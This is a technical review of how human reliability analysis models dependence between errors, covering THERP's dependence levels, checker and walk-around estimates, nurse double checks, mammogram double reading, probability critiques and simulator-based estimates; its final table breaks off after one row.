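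Whaley and colleagues found that SPAR-H's four factors were only some of the mechanisms they needed. Their longer list includes organisational culture, work practices, unreliable instruments, and errors of judgement that lead people to take the wrong course of action. The four factors can also mislead analysts. The same people may perform two actions in the same place within a short time, yet the actions may be independent because they belong to unrelated tasks. In other cases, HERA analysts found dependence between actions years apart, often because of culture or a shared mindset. For instance, if managers tolerate a workaround, two crews can follow the same unsafe routine without either directly influencing the other.

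The grid also shows a weakness in considering only the preceding action. In a busy event, operators may carry out two series of tasks in parallel, so an unrelated action can fall between two dependent ones. The first error in a sequence may also affect the fourth. THERP's formulas leave out both possibilities.

These findings come from events that plants had reason to report, and the reports may leave out steps that seemed unimportant for risk. The findings establish that dependence can span years and different crews, but not how often it does.

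### How far analysts agree

The Nordic project's survey shows how much practice varies. In 2015, He and colleagues received 16 replies from nuclear plants and technical organisations in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Of the respondents, 94% modelled dependence among several human failures after the start of an accident, and 69% modelled it within a single such failure. Half considered pre-accident errors that could disable redundant equipment. Only one modelled dependence between pre-accident errors and errors in responding to the accident. Of the 14 who answered whether dependence was important in their own risk models, eight said yes, two said no and four were unsure or said it depended.

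The Nordic team concluded that practice was not systematic or consistent and was often poorly documented. Some analysts chose a high level only because they had no rule or theory to support a lower one. The team surveyed which kinds of dependence organisations model, but didn't have several analysts grade the same pair of actions. The NRC's US HRA Empirical Study came closer to such a test by having several teams apply each method. The researchers could then separate the analyst's effect from the method's and identify parts of the methods that analysts may use differently. Their conclusion is about HRA methods in general, and they give no error rate for the choice of a dependence level.

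Analysts can also agree with one another and be wrong. In an earlier international study that the Nordic team reviewed, simulator crews had to start an emergency form of cooling called feed and bleed after losing the normal water supply to the steam generators. Every crew that failed to start it before the steam generators dried out did start it before core damage. The crews had more time by then and fewer competing tasks, and new indications suggested that some instruments were unreliable. Most of the teams predicting the crews' performance had used a model based on THERP, and most of the conditional error probabilities they estimated were above the confidence bounds of the simulator results. The scenario was a special case that a PRA wouldn't normally include, but the result supports Whaley and Kelly's emphasis on new information.

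To reduce unnecessary pessimism, the Nordic team proposed five grounds for assuming zero dependence between failures after an accident begins:

- a successful action comes between them
- a long time separates them
- they have distinct cues
- different crews perform the actions
- the second action would be necessary whether or not the first was, and the first failure doesn't add much to the workload

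The team considered the last of these less effective than the others. Some of the literature behind the rules adds conditions, such as low stress. Even so, the HERA findings are evidence against treating time or a change of crew as sufficient grounds. Whaley and colleagues also point out that an intervening success may do nothing to prevent dependence if it is unrelated to the failed task. A written rule can help analysts agree on a level, but that level may still be wrong.

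### A fuzzy-logic scheme

Another approach is to write down an expert's rules and have a computer apply them. In *Comparing the Treatment of Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks and Fuzzy Expert Systems*, Baraldi, Podofillini and colleagues argue that when experts assign levels directly, their reasoning is hard for others to trace or repeat. They also criticise existing decision trees for not making the basis of their rules clear.

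The scheme has four inputs: how close the tasks are in time, and how similar their cues, goals and performers are. The program first combines cues and goals into a measure of how related the tasks are. Relatedness is high if the cues match completely but the goals have nothing in common, and medium if the goals match completely but the cues don't match at all. The program then combines relatedness with the time and performer inputs to give one of THERP's five levels. An expert supplies 24 rules for the extreme combinations, and the program interpolates the rest.

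Fuzzy logic allows an input to belong partly to two categories. A gap between tasks might count as partly short and partly medium, so the analyst doesn't have to draw a sharp line. The program applies each rule to the degree that its conditions hold and combines the results. In the reactor example, the answer would change gradually as the judgement about 70 minutes changed, rather than jumping from moderate to complete dependence as it does in the SPAR-H table.

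Two analysts who enter the same inputs will get the same answer, and a reviewer can see which rules produced it. Analysts may still disagree about how similar two sets of cues are, and the experts who write the rules may also disagree. *A fuzzy set-based approach for modeling dependence among human errors* (Zio and Baraldi, 2009) applied such a system to two tasks in a nuclear accident scenario. The study tested the system on a working model and didn't collect rules from real experts.

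The choice of software also affects the level. Baraldi and colleagues used the same 24 rules to build a second version of the scheme as a Bayesian network, which represents the relationships between factors as conditional probabilities. The two versions gave similar levels of dependence when the tasks were closely related, but the network consistently gave higher levels when they were only weakly related.

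## One person checking another: handbook estimates and measured double checks

When a second person checks the first person's work, the analyst needs the conditional probability that the checker misses an error the first person made. The analyst can get it by choosing a dependence level, but Swain and Guttmann also estimate it directly for common kinds of checking. They treat the checker as a recovery factor, something that can catch an error before it does harm. They give people little or no credit for checking their own work.

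### The handbook's figures for checkers

The table gives the main estimates from the 1980 draft. The last column converts each estimate into a dependence weight, assuming the checker would have a basic error probability of .01 if they did the task alone.

| Kind of check | Probability of missing an error | Implied weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | .10 | .09 |
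| Routine check without written material | .20 | .19 |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | .05 | .04 |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a separate measurement | .01 | 0 |
| One partner reads out the steps and checks the other's work | .5 | about .5 |
| Second checker, after a first checker has missed the error | .5 | about .5 |

An ordinary check therefore falls between low and moderate dependence, and a check without written material falls between moderate and high. Only a checker who does something close to the original task counts as independent.

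Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They kept the WASH-1400 estimate of .10 for the probability that a checker misses an error, halved it for one-off checks because a break in routine makes people more alert, and doubled it for checks without written material. Their evidence came from weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare, when the job was passive and when they had to look for several types of defect at once. The uncertainty range for a routine check without written material runs from .10 to .9, so the checker might catch anywhere from one error in ten to nine in ten.

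Swain and Guttmann give separate figures for checks on valves. A checker has a .1 chance of missing a valve that an operator forgot. For errors of commission, the checker's error probability is usually ten times the operator's, up to a limit of .9. If an operator has tagged a valve but not turned it all the way, the checker will miss this half the time, because the tag draws the checker's attention. Swain and Guttmann halve the figures when an operator checks a maintenance worker's work, since they expect people to take more care when checking someone from another trade. They give no credit for a check of the paperwork alone.

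They are also sceptical about adding more checkers. In an experiment by Harris and Chaney at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two found about 15% more each. If we read these as percentages of all the defects, the first inspection missed 55% and the first two together missed 40%. The second inspection therefore missed 40/55, or 73%, of what the first had missed. With equally good and independent inspections it would have missed 55%. The implied dependence weight is

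w = (.73 − .55)/(1 − .55) = .39.

Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Swain and Guttmann expected worse results in a power plant, because the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, while a second or third checker in a plant may see the job as make-work. Swain and Guttmann therefore assumed high dependence between successive checkers and gave no credit for more than two. Under this rule, the chance that a routine error gets past two checkers is .10 × .5 = .05, and it is still .05 with five checkers.

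Some people argue that a check can backfire because workers grow careless when they know someone will look over their work. Swain and Guttmann knew of no case where this had outweighed the benefit. The worker's own error rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel out the benefit of a checker who misses 10% of errors, or double if the checker misses 50%.

### When the check is only a formality

These estimates assume that the checker carries out the check as intended. Swain and Guttmann estimated only a .001 chance that someone fails to start a required check, but they thought people misused checklists about half the time, for example by doing several steps and then ticking them all off together. Some of their reviewers thought even that estimate of misuse was optimistic.

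They describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque independently, then read the meter on the wrench over a worker's shoulder as the worker tightened a part. In practice, the inspector asked the worker for the correct value. The worker looked at the inspector instead of the meter and stopped tightening when the inspector said the torque was right. An analyst who credited this check with catching nine errors in ten would underestimate the joint error probability by a factor of ten.

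### Several operators in one control room

Operators in a control room back each other up without a formal check. For an emergency task about 30 minutes after a large pipe break, WASH-1400 gave each of three operators an error probability of .1 and put the chance that all three would fail at about .001, the result if their errors were independent. By 1980, Swain and Guttmann thought this estimate might have been too optimistic.

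Under their revised rules, the analyst adds people as they would arrive. For the first 5 minutes of an abnormal event, the analyst counts only one operator. The analyst then adds the shift supervisor, with moderate to high dependence on the operator. After 20 minutes, the analyst can add another qualified operator, with high to complete dependence on the other two. This person may have little experience, and more people talking may add to the stress. The analyst never counts more than three people, even hours into the event.

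If each person has a basic error probability of .1, the most favourable reading of these rules gives .1 × .229 × .55, or about .013. The least favourable gives .1 × .55 × 1 = .055. These results are about 13 and 55 times the earlier figure. However, Swain and Guttmann found that the change made essentially no difference to the result of the WASH-1400 analysis they reworked.

They had no data on teams in emergencies, but they cite the engineer Thomas Sheridan's comments on the Three Mile Island accident. He suggested that operators can reinforce one another's mistaken impressions, which could make a team less reliable than one person thinking carefully. The formulas cannot represent this, because even under complete dependence, the calculated failure probability for a group is no higher than for its first member alone.

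### The walk-around

The routine inspection tour, or walk-around, is a weaker safeguard than a direct check because nobody tells the inspector what to look for, and the inspector expects to find everything in order. Swain and Guttmann based their estimate on laboratory research on memory, in which people recognised about 25% of a large set of items a day after seeing them. They subtracted 15 percentage points for the inspector's expectation that nothing is wrong, which left a 10% chance of noticing a valve in the wrong position on the first day.

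The probability of missing the valve then rises from .9 to .95 on the second day, .975 on the third, .99 on the fourth and .999 on each of the next 26. The probability of missing it on all 30 days is

.9 × .95 × .975 × .99 × .999^26 = .804,

which leaves the 20% chance of detection given earlier for one inspector. For three independent inspectors, the 48% comes from 1 − .804³.

Swain and Guttmann allowed for dependence by applying the formulas to each day's figure. With moderate dependence, the evening inspector's chance of missing the valve on the first day rises from .9 to (1 + 6 × .9)/7 = .914, and the chance over 30 days is .830. With high dependence, the night inspector's first-day figure is (1 + .9)/2 = .95, and the 30-day figure is .898. The chance that all three inspectors miss the valve is .804 × .830 × .898 = .60, which gives the 40% chance of detection.

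The inspector's familiarity with the scene matters much more than the link between shifts. If one shift could send a different person every day for 30 days, each would have the first-day chance of 10%, and the chance that at least one would find the valve would be 1 − .9^30 = .96. Swain and Guttmann assumed that after a week away an inspector is as likely to notice the valve as on the first day, so seven people taking turns would do about as well. Sending the same person round twice per shift would raise the 20% only to 22%.

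Changing what the inspector expects has an even larger effect. If a supervisor asks the inspector to check a particular valve, the estimated chance of missing a fault there drops from .9 to .001. A checklist that gives each item's correct position lowers it to .01 if the inspector uses it properly. None of these figures come from observing walk-arounds in plants, but they explain why Swain and Guttmann trusted a checker with a specific question far more than one with a general duty to look.

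### Double checks of medication

Hospitals have produced much better data on checking, because many require two nurses to verify a drug before giving it. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues for ending mandatory double checks, relying largely on two studies by Westbrook's own team.

In one of them, observers followed 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts to find errors. Hospital policy required an independent double check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect, for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did this for only 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, they shared information that could influence the second nurse, such as the name of the drug, which is the same mistake the torque inspector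 made. The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

The error rate was about 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or none.

We can't calculate a dependence weight from this study because we don't know how many errors the first nurse made before the check or how many of them the second nurse caught. The observers compared only errors in the doses as given. The group without a full check was also small, at 231 doses, and nurses may have skipped the check for reasons related to the risk.

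Double checks looked more useful when nurses chose them. A second check was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one on 416. The error rate was 29 per 100 for the checked doses and 37 per 100 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower for the checked doses. A colleague who is told that the nurse is unsure has a reason to look for a mistake, much like the handbook's one-off checker. But nurses decided which doses to have checked, and less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, so the difference may partly reflect differences in the doses and the nurses.

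Other evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found 13 studies, which varied considerably in quality. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. If the first nurse made errors at the same rate in both conditions, the second nurse missed 2.12/2.98, or 71%, of them. That implies a weight of about .7, between high and complete dependence. The assumption of equal error rates may be wrong, since a nurse working alone may take more care.

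*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, a retrospective hospital audit, is more favourable to double checks, linking them to lower odds that a medication error would cause possible or probable harm. However, the audit compared errors with one another, so it didn't measure how many errors the checks prevented.

Westbrook also cites a study of an American paediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months. We would expect this if the checks caught very few errors, but the result doesn't measure how often a second nurse misses what the first nurse missed.

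A signature is weak evidence of what the second nurse did. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a study that simulated giving opioids, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. They checked the dose 48% of the time and each of the other items less than 30% of the time. The main barriers to double-checking include interruptions, high workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review.

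### What happens when nurses do check independently

Simulations with planted errors come closer to measuring dependence, because the researchers know which errors were there to find. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double checks caught more errors than single checks but still missed many. In one comparison, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check caught a planted error, compared with 2 of 22 assigned to single-check.

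These results imply negative dependence between the two checks. A single check missed the error 91% of the time, so two independent checks would have missed it about 83% of the time, but the double-checking pairs missed it only 67% of the time. With so few pairs, chance could easily explain the gap. Two nurses talking through a dose might also notice something that neither would notice alone.

Westbrook's team ran a larger simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in 41 pairs, and each pair did both single checks and enforced independent double checks, in random order. Across 1,160 doses, there were 640 opportunities to detect an error. The table shows how often the nurses missed an error, and the weights calculated from these figures, assuming that each nurse in a pair detects errors as well as a nurse checking alone.

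| Nurses | Single check misses | Double check misses | Second nurse misses, given that the first missed | Implied weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | .337 | .223 | .66 | .49 |
| Five or more years' experience | .368 | .175 | .48 | .17 |
| Less than five years' experience | .270 | .330 | over 1 | none |

The overall weight is almost exactly THERP's value for high dependence, and the weight for experienced nurses is close to its value for moderate dependence. This agreement is weak evidence, because combining the opposite ends of the confidence intervals for the two overall miss rates gives weights from about .12 to .93.

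Less experienced nurses missed more errors with a double check than alone, so no weight between 0 and 1 fits their raw figures. After adjustment, their detection rates were about the same either way, which would correspond to complete dependence.

Westbrook attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Each nurse was about 10% less likely to detect an error when working in a pair than when checking alone, though pairs still detected more errors than single nurses did. For less experienced nurses, the drop was larger and cancelled out the benefit of the second check.

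This result counts against Swain and Guttmann's confidence that a check hardly ever makes the first person's work worse. It also means the weights in the table combine two effects. The second nurse may miss an error because it is hard for anyone to see, or both nurses may be trying less hard because there are two of them. Keeping the nurses from sharing information doesn't solve either problem. Most of the nurses told the researchers that independent double checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

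### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening is another setting where two people examine the same item, an X-ray image of the breast. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, are standard in Europe, while a single reader is the norm in the United States. Reporting systems in the United Kingdom let the second reader see the first reader's opinion. Second readers who can't see it recall more women for further tests and detect more cancers than those who can.

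In Norway's programme, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a consensus discussion (*Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*). During the first 20 years, 7% of examinations went to consensus and about 3.2% led to a recall. A second reader's suspicion can therefore be overruled at consensus and not lead to a recall.

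*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a Dutch programme where neither reader saw the other's result, adding the second reader raised cancer detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Other researchers had found similar detection rates for single and double reading in programmes with different designs.

The Dutch detection figures would give a dependence weight if we also knew how many cancers both readers missed. For two equally good readers, misses would be independent if the images contained 7.12 visible cancers per 1,000 screens. The weight would be .43 with 8 visible cancers and .66 with 10. The improvement from 6.2 to 7.0 is therefore compatible with dependence ranging from zero to a level above high dependence.

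The British figures have the same gap. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 670 cancers found by screening. The two readers had disagreed about 57 of them. The second reader had identified 69% of those, or about 39, and the first had identified the other 18 or so. If both readers missed only one further cancer, their misses would be roughly independent. If they both missed 47, the second reader's dependence on the first would be high. Those 47 would add only 7% to the cancers in the audit, so even a small number of shared misses would greatly change the estimated dependence. The same cancers were plausibly hard for both readers, since 85% of the abnormalities they disagreed about measured 15 millimetres or less.

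Some of the missing cases later appear as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied these alongside the readers' agreement in a programme with independent double reading. But an interval cancer may have been too small to see at screening, or may not have existed yet. To estimate the weight, researchers would have to review the earlier images and count only the cancers a reader could have seen.

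## What the formulas assume about probability

THERP's formulas give the probability that a second task fails after the first has failed. They also imply an overall failure rate for the second task and, if more tasks follow, a pattern of failures across them. These implications are easy to overlook, and some are hard to defend.

### A copied outcome or a fresh one

Call the basic error probabilities of the two tasks A and B. The failure and success formulas together describe a mixture. With probability w, the second outcome copies the first, whether failure or success. With probability 1 − w, the second task fails with probability B, independently of the first. The second task therefore fails with probability w + (1 − w)B after a failure and (1 − w)B after a success, which matches the formulas.

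The gap between these two probabilities is w, whatever A and B are. Under high dependence, for example, the second task's probability of failure is 50 percentage points higher if the first task fails than if it succeeds.

Averaging over the two cases gives the second task's overall failure rate:

A × [w + (1 − w)B] + (1 − A) × (1 − w)B = wA + (1 − w)B.

This equals B only if A = B or w = 0. Otherwise, dependence moves the second task's failure rate towards the first task's. Under complete dependence the two rates are equal. Swain and Guttmann openly accept this, and in their equations a completely dependent sequence fails with the first task's probability even when the later tasks have different basic values.

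When the two basic values are equal, w is also the correlation coefficient between the two failures. If both values are p, the covariance is p[w + (1 − w)p] − p², which simplifies to wp(1 − p). Dividing by the variance of each outcome, p(1 − p), gives a correlation of w. With unequal values, the same dependence level can correspond to quite different correlations. High dependence between tasks with basic values of .01 and .001 gives a correlation of .67 if the less reliable task comes first and .21 if it comes second.

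All this assumes that the analyst uses both sets of formulas, and Boring notes that analysts rarely consider successes. Suppose an analyst raises the error probability after a failure but leaves it at B after a success. The second task's overall failure rate is then B + wA(1 − B), which is always higher than B. With two valves, basic values of .01, high dependence and 10,000 occasions, the operator forgets the second valve about 150 times instead of 100. The joint error probability is the same either way, but the analyst has unintentionally modeled the operator as less reliable overall.

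### Double failures that outnumber single ones

When two tasks have unequal basic values, the formulas can give results that contradict those values. In the handbook's example, the basic values are .01 and .001. With high dependence and the less reliable task first, the formula implies that both tasks fail on about 500 of every 100,000 occasions, although the task with a basic value of .001 should fail on only 100.

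A joint probability cannot exceed the probability of either event. If B is smaller than A, the conditional probability of the second failure can therefore be at most B/A, which Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, call maximum positive dependence. B/A is .1 in this example, and the formula for high dependence gives .5005, which is above this limit. In Herberger and Boring's example, a plant is running with probability .7, and a safety system triggers with probability .04. Even if every trigger happens while the plant is running, the probability of a trigger given that the plant is running is .04/.7, or .057. The formula for low dependence gives .088, which is also too high.

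Herberger and Boring compare their limit of .057 with a THERP range of .028 to .7. This comparison is mistaken, because the THERP figures are joint probabilities and .057 is conditional. THERP's conditional probabilities range from .04 to 1, and the largest possible joint probability is .04. THERP exceeds the limit whether conditional or joint probabilities are compared, so the mistake doesn't affect the objection.

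They also prove that the formulas agree with Bayes' law only when the two basic values are equal. Bayes' law requires the joint probability to come out the same whichever event the calculation starts from. Using the formula in both directions gives

A[w + (1 − w)B] = B[w + (1 − w)A],

and the terms containing AB cancel to leave wA = wB. A defender of THERP could object to this step, since Swain and Guttmann never used the formula to reason backwards from the second task to the first. The limit on the joint probability doesn't depend on it.

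When the basic values are small, the high-dependence formula breaks the limit once the first task's value is about twice the second's. The moderate-dependence formula breaks it at about seven times, and the low-dependence formula at about 20 times. Swain and Guttmann's defence, that the values usually differ by less than a factor of three, therefore works for low and moderate dependence but not for high dependence.

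### What a basic probability describes

A better reply is that .001 is the failure rate of the second task done by itself. Swain and Guttmann define a basic error probability as the chance of error on a task treated as "an isolated entity, unaffected by any other task". When the second task follows the first, its failure rate is .0055, so a joint probability of .005 is possible. The four paths through the event tree have valid probabilities that add up to 1, so the formulas are consistent with the laws of probability.

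This reply works best for direct dependence. An operator flustered by failing the first task may well fail the second more often than if it were done alone. The reply works badly for common causes, such as poor lighting that makes two gauges hard to read. An error rate measured over a year for either gauge would already include the badly lit days. An analyst who learns that both gauges suffer from the same lighting knows which errors will coincide, but has no reason to change how often either error happens. The formulas change the rates anyway. When a task with a basic value of .001 follows one with a basic value of .01, its error rate rises to .0055. If the order is reversed, the error rate of the .01 task falls to .0055.

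The reply also makes basic probabilities harder to obtain. People usually do tasks in sequences, so records of their errors already include any effect of earlier tasks. When Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from simulator sessions, they assumed that earlier actions had influenced every action they observed. They therefore used .001, SPAR-H's standard figure for an action, as the basic value instead of the observed failure rates. An analyst who does use an observed rate puts an overall rate into a formula that needs the rate for the task in isolation, and Herberger and Boring's objection then applies in full.

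Herberger and Boring propose new equations that stay within the limit. They place high dependence halfway between independence and maximum positive dependence, intermediate dependence halfway between independence and high, and low dependence halfway between independence and intermediate. The weights are therefore 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, applied to the distance from B to the limit rather than from B to 1. For the handbook's two tasks, high dependence then gives a joint probability of .0005 in either order. The equations also cover negative dependence, by measuring towards the smallest possible overlap instead of the largest. For rare errors, the smallest possible overlap is usually zero.

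One drawback of the new equations is that low dependence gives a conditional probability of .13 when both basic values are .01, compared with .06 in THERP. This partly brings back the large first step that led Swain and Guttmann to reject an evenly spaced scale. The cap can also be wrong. If the .001 describes the second task in isolation, and a failure on the first task disrupts the second half the time, then the correct value is .5 and the new figure of .05 is ten times too low. The choice between the two sets of equations depends on where the analyst's numbers came from.

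### Longer sequences

With three or more tasks, THERP applies the copying one step at a time, so each outcome depends directly only on the one before. If the basic values are equal, the correlation is w² between tasks two steps apart and w³ between tasks three steps apart. These correlations are .25 and .125 under high dependence. Under moderate dependence they are about .02 and .003, so the first and third tasks are nearly independent.

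Swain and Guttmann accepted this as a simplification, and preferred to wait for better data before giving earlier tasks weights of their own.

A year after the handbook's draft, Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, offered a different rule. They worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory and were interested in workers who test or calibrate several components in order. In their view, a third failure after two failures should be more likely than a second failure after one. Their rule takes the conditional probability reached so far and moves it a fraction k of the remaining distance to 1. If each task has a basic error probability p, the nth task fails after n − 1 failures in a row with probability

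1 − (1 − p)(1 − k)^(n−1).

For two tasks, this is THERP's failure formula with k in place of w. The models differ from the third task onwards. With p = .01 and k = 1/2, the conditional probabilities of failure on the second through fifth tasks are .505, .753, .876 and .938 in Samanta and Mitra's model, while in THERP under high dependence they stay at .505. The chance of five failures in a row is about .0031 in Samanta and Mitra's model and .00065 in THERP.

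In their model, the next task after a correct action fails with probability p, however many failures came before. They argue that a correct action ends the influence of earlier errors. This assumption suits a worker who has slipped into a bad routine and then out of it, but not one who is following a misleading instruction.

Samanta and Mitra used the model to compare designs. One system has two components, and a worker has a .001 chance of disabling each. Another has three components, with a .01 chance for each. Either system works as long as one of its components does. If errors are independent, both systems fail once in a million occasions. If k exceeds about .032, the system with two components is safer. They concluded that in many cases it may be better to make each action more reliable and use a different type of system than to try to reduce dependence.

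### Easterling's average over conditions

In an appendix to Swain and Guttmann's chapter on dependence, R. G. Easterling, of Sandia's statistics, computing and human factors division, starts from the shared conditions themselves. The analyst lists the conditions under which people might do the two tasks, so that exactly one applies on any occasion. They could be different operators, one operator's good and bad days, or different plants. Writing C₁, C₂ and so on for the conditions, the joint error probability is

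P(A and B) = Σ P(Cᵢ) × P(A given Cᵢ) × P(B given A and Cᵢ).

The formula separates the two sources of dependence. The variation in error probabilities across conditions represents common causes. The last term represents direct dependence by allowing the first error to affect the second task under a given condition. According to Boring, the five levels model direct dependence effectively, but when analysts apply them to shared conditions, the result doesn't change with those conditions.

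Easterling expected analysts to rarely have data for all the terms, and suggested that three conditions, good, fair and poor, might be enough. The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. Both tasks have the same error probability under each condition, with no direct dependence between them.

| Conditions | Share of occasions | Error probability for each task | Contribution to P(A) | Contribution to P(A and B) |
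|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | .80 | .005 | .0040 | .00002 |
| Fair | .15 | .02 | .0030 | .00006 |
| Poor | .05 | .06 | .0030 | .00018 |
| All | 1 | | .0100 | .00026 |

The chance of a second error after a first is .00026/.01 = .026, or 2.6 times the overall rate. The first error is a sign of poor conditions and does not cause the second. The probability of poor conditions rises from 5% to 30% after one error and to 69% after two, so the chance of a third error after two is higher again, at .047. The overall failure rate of the second task stays at .01, so the calculation also avoids the problem with unequal values.

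It also differs from the step-by-step models in how it treats a success. If the first task fails and the second succeeds, the chance of failing the third is still .025, because one success on a task that usually succeeds is weak evidence about the conditions. Samanta and Mitra's rule would return the chance to .01, and THERP's would put it slightly below .01.

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, do the same calculation in two steps. They first use the failure of one action to update the probabilities of the shared factor's states. For example, if two actions rely on the same procedure, failing the first is evidence that the procedure is confusing. They then average the second action's error probability over those states, using the updated probabilities. When there is no direct dependence, this gives the same joint probability as Easterling's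 formula.

Even THERP's low dependence implies more variation in error probability than the invented figures contain. In those figures, people are twelve times as likely to make an error in poor conditions as in good ones, yet the implied weight is only .016, about a third of the weight for low dependence. Easterling gave a second version for conditions that vary continuously, in which error probabilities follow a lognormal distribution. If 90% of operators have error probabilities within a factor of five of the median, and each operator has the same probability on both tasks, a second error is again about 2.6 times as likely after a first as it is overall. Easterling recommended this version only where there is strong justification, because its assumptions are harder to inspect. To get high dependence from shared conditions alone when the overall error rate is .01, about half of all errors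 would have to come from conditions in which almost everyone fails.

### Adjusting the odds

Easterling thought direct dependence would probably be the hardest part to estimate. The analyst has to ask whether the person knows that the first task has failed, whether a second person assumes it went well, and whether the tasks are physically linked, as when a worker sets one dial and then lines up another with it.

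One way to turn the answers into a number is to multiply the odds of the second error, meaning its probability divided by the probability of no error. In Easterling's example, the second task has an error probability of .01, and a fairly strong direct dependence multiplies the odds by 100, from .01/.99 to about 1.01. The resulting error probability is about .5. The formula for high dependence gives almost the same result here, but the two methods give very different results for other basic error probabilities.

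| Error probability of the second task before adjustment | After a failure, high dependence | After a failure, odds multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | .55 | .92 |
| .01 | .505 | .50 |
| .001 | .5005 | .091 |

With a fixed odds ratio, replacing a checker who misses 1 error in 100 with one who misses 1 in 1,000 makes the second miss less than a fifth as likely, whereas a dependence level mostly doesn't reflect the second person's greater care. Easterling chose the odds ratio of 100 as an illustration, so the example doesn't show which pattern is closer to real behaviour. Multiplying the odds also doesn't guarantee that the joint probability stays below the second task's overall rate, so the analyst still has to know which kind of rate the starting figure is.

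### Items that fool everyone

Shared conditions matter most when several people check the same item. Suppose that each checker misses 10% of faulty items, and that 5% of faulty items are missed by everyone, perhaps because nobody following the standard instructions could see the fault. Each checker then misses about 5.3% of the remaining faulty items, independently of the other checkers.

The chance that two checkers both miss a fault is .05 + .95 × .053², or .053. The second checker therefore misses 53% of what the first missed. The formula for high dependence gives (1 + .1)/2, or 55%. An analyst with records for pairs of checkers would reasonably conclude that high dependence fits the records well.

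The next table shows what happens as the number of checkers grows. For Samanta and Mitra's rule, k is 1/2.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if 5% of items fool everyone | All miss, THERP with high dependence | All miss, Samanta and Mitra's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .100 | .100 | .100 |
| 2 | .053 | .055 | .055 |
| 3 | .050 | .030 | .043 |
| 4 | .050 | .017 | .038 |
| 5 | .050 | .009 | .036 |

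With five checkers, THERP's estimate is too low by a factor of more than five because it assumes that each new checker has the same 45% chance of catching what everyone before has missed. Items that no checker can catch make up 5% of all faulty items, 50% of those that one checker has missed, and 95% of those that two have missed. The third checker's chance of missing the fault is therefore about .95. The gap between high and complete dependence looks small for a single step, but compounded over the last three checkers it accounts for the whole discrepancy.

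Samanta and Mitra's rule does better because its conditional probabilities rise towards 1. With these values, the chance that everyone misses the fault never falls below about .034, however many checkers there are. But the choice of k sets this floor, and the analyst has no reason to expect the floor to match the share of items whose fault every checker would miss.

Swain and Guttmann's rule of giving no credit for more than two checkers works better here than their formulas, because it would leave the estimate at .055, close to the true figure. In the factory experiment they cited, inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. That result also fits better with the inspectors being unable to find some defects than with their having a constant chance of finding each remaining one.

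An analyst who suspects such items can put them into the event tree directly. The first branch separates items that fool everyone from ordinary items, and the later branches treat the checkers as independent for the ordinary ones. This is Easterling's formula with two conditions. Adding more checkers of the same kind can reduce only the misses among ordinary items. Reducing the other .05 requires a checker with different information or a different method, whether the items are valve positions, drug doses or an AI system's outputs.

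An analyst can't tell which model to use from records of only two checkers. Out of 1,000 faulty items, both checkers would miss about 53 if some items fool everyone and about 55 under high dependence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding a third checker would let the analyst distinguish the models, since all three would miss about 50 items in the first case and 30 in the second.

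## Estimating dependence from simulator data

At a conference in July 2026, Yang and Park presented a preliminary attempt to replace THERP's assumed weights with ones estimated from people's mistakes on a simulated reactor.

### The startup experiment

The data come from the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) at Idaho National Laboratory, which recorded 36 students and 36 professional operators on two simulators much simpler than a real control room. Yang and Park used the students' results on one of these, the Compact Nuclear Simulator, because the professionals rarely made errors in the experiment. In the scenario they analysed, a student follows a written procedure to raise the reactor's power from 2% to 50% without causing an automatic shutdown. They selected 11 actions that at least one student had failed or that could contribute to the whole startup failing.

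To estimate the weight for a pair of actions, they solve the general formula for w. If the first action fails in f runs, and both actions fail in m of those, then

w = (m/f − N)/(1 − N),

where N is the second action's basic error probability. They set any negative result to zero. The table gives their eight example estimates, with each action identified by its step number in the procedure.

| Steps | Runs | Runs in which both failed | Failure rate of first step | Second step's failure rate after a failure on the first | Estimated weight |
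|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 15 | 2 | .25 | .53 | 53% |
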